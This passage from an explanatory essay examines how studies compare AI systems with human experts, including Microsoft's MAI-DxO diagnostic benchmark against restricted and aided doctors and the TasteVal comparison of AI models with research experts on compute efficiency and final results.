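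Even the corrected comparison was uneven, because in one virology test the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini only had to pick a single right answer. The format makes a big difference to scores. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but on the harder one o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The audit covered only three reports and one subject, so it cannot show how common such problems are.

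### Doctors without their usual aids

Microsoft made a similar claim about medicine in June 2025. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that its MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, a rate "more than four times higher" than experienced physicians'.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system received a few sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A language model with access to the case file supplied the results. In its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO reached 85.5%. The 21 doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%.

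As with SuperGLUE, the two figures came from different sets of questions. The doctors worked only on the 56 newest cases, completing an average of 36 each, while the AI figure covered all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap. OpenAI's o3, the model that MAI-DxO ran on, also marked the answers, but Microsoft's own doctors re-marked 56 diagnoses from each side and disagreed with its marks only five times, so the marking is unlikely to explain the gap either.

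The doctors' working conditions matter more. Microsoft barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources. Nori and colleagues explained that the cases were on the internet, so a search might have turned up the answer. King and Nori added that the doctors worked without colleagues or textbooks, to allow a fair comparison with "raw human performance". But patients do not normally want a doctor to work without available references. All 21 doctors were also generalists, who would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

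In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticized these restrictions and considered 21 generalists too few for broad conclusions. The small number is a minor problem because even the best doctor scored less than half the machine's score. Their objection to the restrictions was more serious, and Microsoft later tested it.

The journal Science published the new results in October 2026. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a story on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the system scored 83%, doctors with textbooks and web search 36%, and generalists without aids 22%. The aids therefore closed 14 of the 61 points between the unaided doctors and the machine, so the original restriction accounted for less than a quarter of the machine's lead.

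The choice of baseline also affected the news coverage. The Korean story's subheading described the system as 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, a figure from the comparison with unaided generalists. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate, which fits the comparison with aided doctors. The title of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) named neither the task nor the people compared with the system.

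The Korean story also cited the technology site TechCrunch, which objected that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues had also asked whether to compare an AI system with one doctor or a whole hospital team, and argued that no single doctor could master so many fields. They are probably right, but this test cannot show whether the system is better than a team. The correct answers are the diagnoses published with the cases, which often took several specialists to reach, so a machine can at best match them. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the test could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

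Two other studies suggest that AI systems can beat doctors who have their normal resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial in which 50 doctors worked on written cases. Doctors with conventional resources had a median score of 74%, and those who could also use a language model scored 76%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with only conventional resources. The 2-point difference is more relevant to a hospital that intends to give doctors an AI assistant.

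The other study used real patients' records from an emergency department in Boston. WRVO (2026), a US public radio station, reported that an AI model made better diagnoses overall than two experienced physicians, using only the information available at the time. This is a more realistic test than a set of famous puzzles, but two doctors are too few to represent a profession, as were IBM's three transcribers. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to compare its system's recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also in Boston.

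### Experts with the same budget as the machine

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built a much stronger human baseline. They gave AI models and 24 experts eight research problems in AI, such as choosing a model's training data. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote everyone's code. Each had 40 hours of computing on one chip, within 120 hours overall.

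The experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject before starting. An average human attempt cost $9,123, including salary, compared with $282 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model.

At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline. With 24 attempts at eight problems, the baseline is typically the best of about three people, a lower standard than the best of 24. It still favors the humans, because each model's score is an average over six attempts. Opus 5.5 was nevertheless 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

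The size of the lead depends on the metric. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final results, measured as improvement over a weak starting solution. By that measure, Opus 5.5 was only 14% ahead. Both figures can be right because progress usually slows towards the end of a project. Suppose an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score of 91, while a model reaches 91 after 17 hours and finishes at 93. The model is more than twice as efficient, but its final result is only slightly better.

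How fast AI appears to be improving also depends on the metric. The leading models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by efficiency, but about every 15 months since 2023 when measured by final results. Jaffe and Sherburn report both trends in their abstract.

Every problem came with a reliable score that showed whether an idea had worked, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never tried this harder version, so the result does not show that they would have outperformed the model.

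The experts also had to design and interpret their experiments without AI assistance. This is reasonable for a study of whether a model's judgment can replace a person's, but many AI researchers now use AI tools every day, so the rule resembles Microsoft's ban on textbooks and search engines. A laboratory deciding how to staff a project would also want to know how well experts do with AI assistance, but the study had no group that used it.
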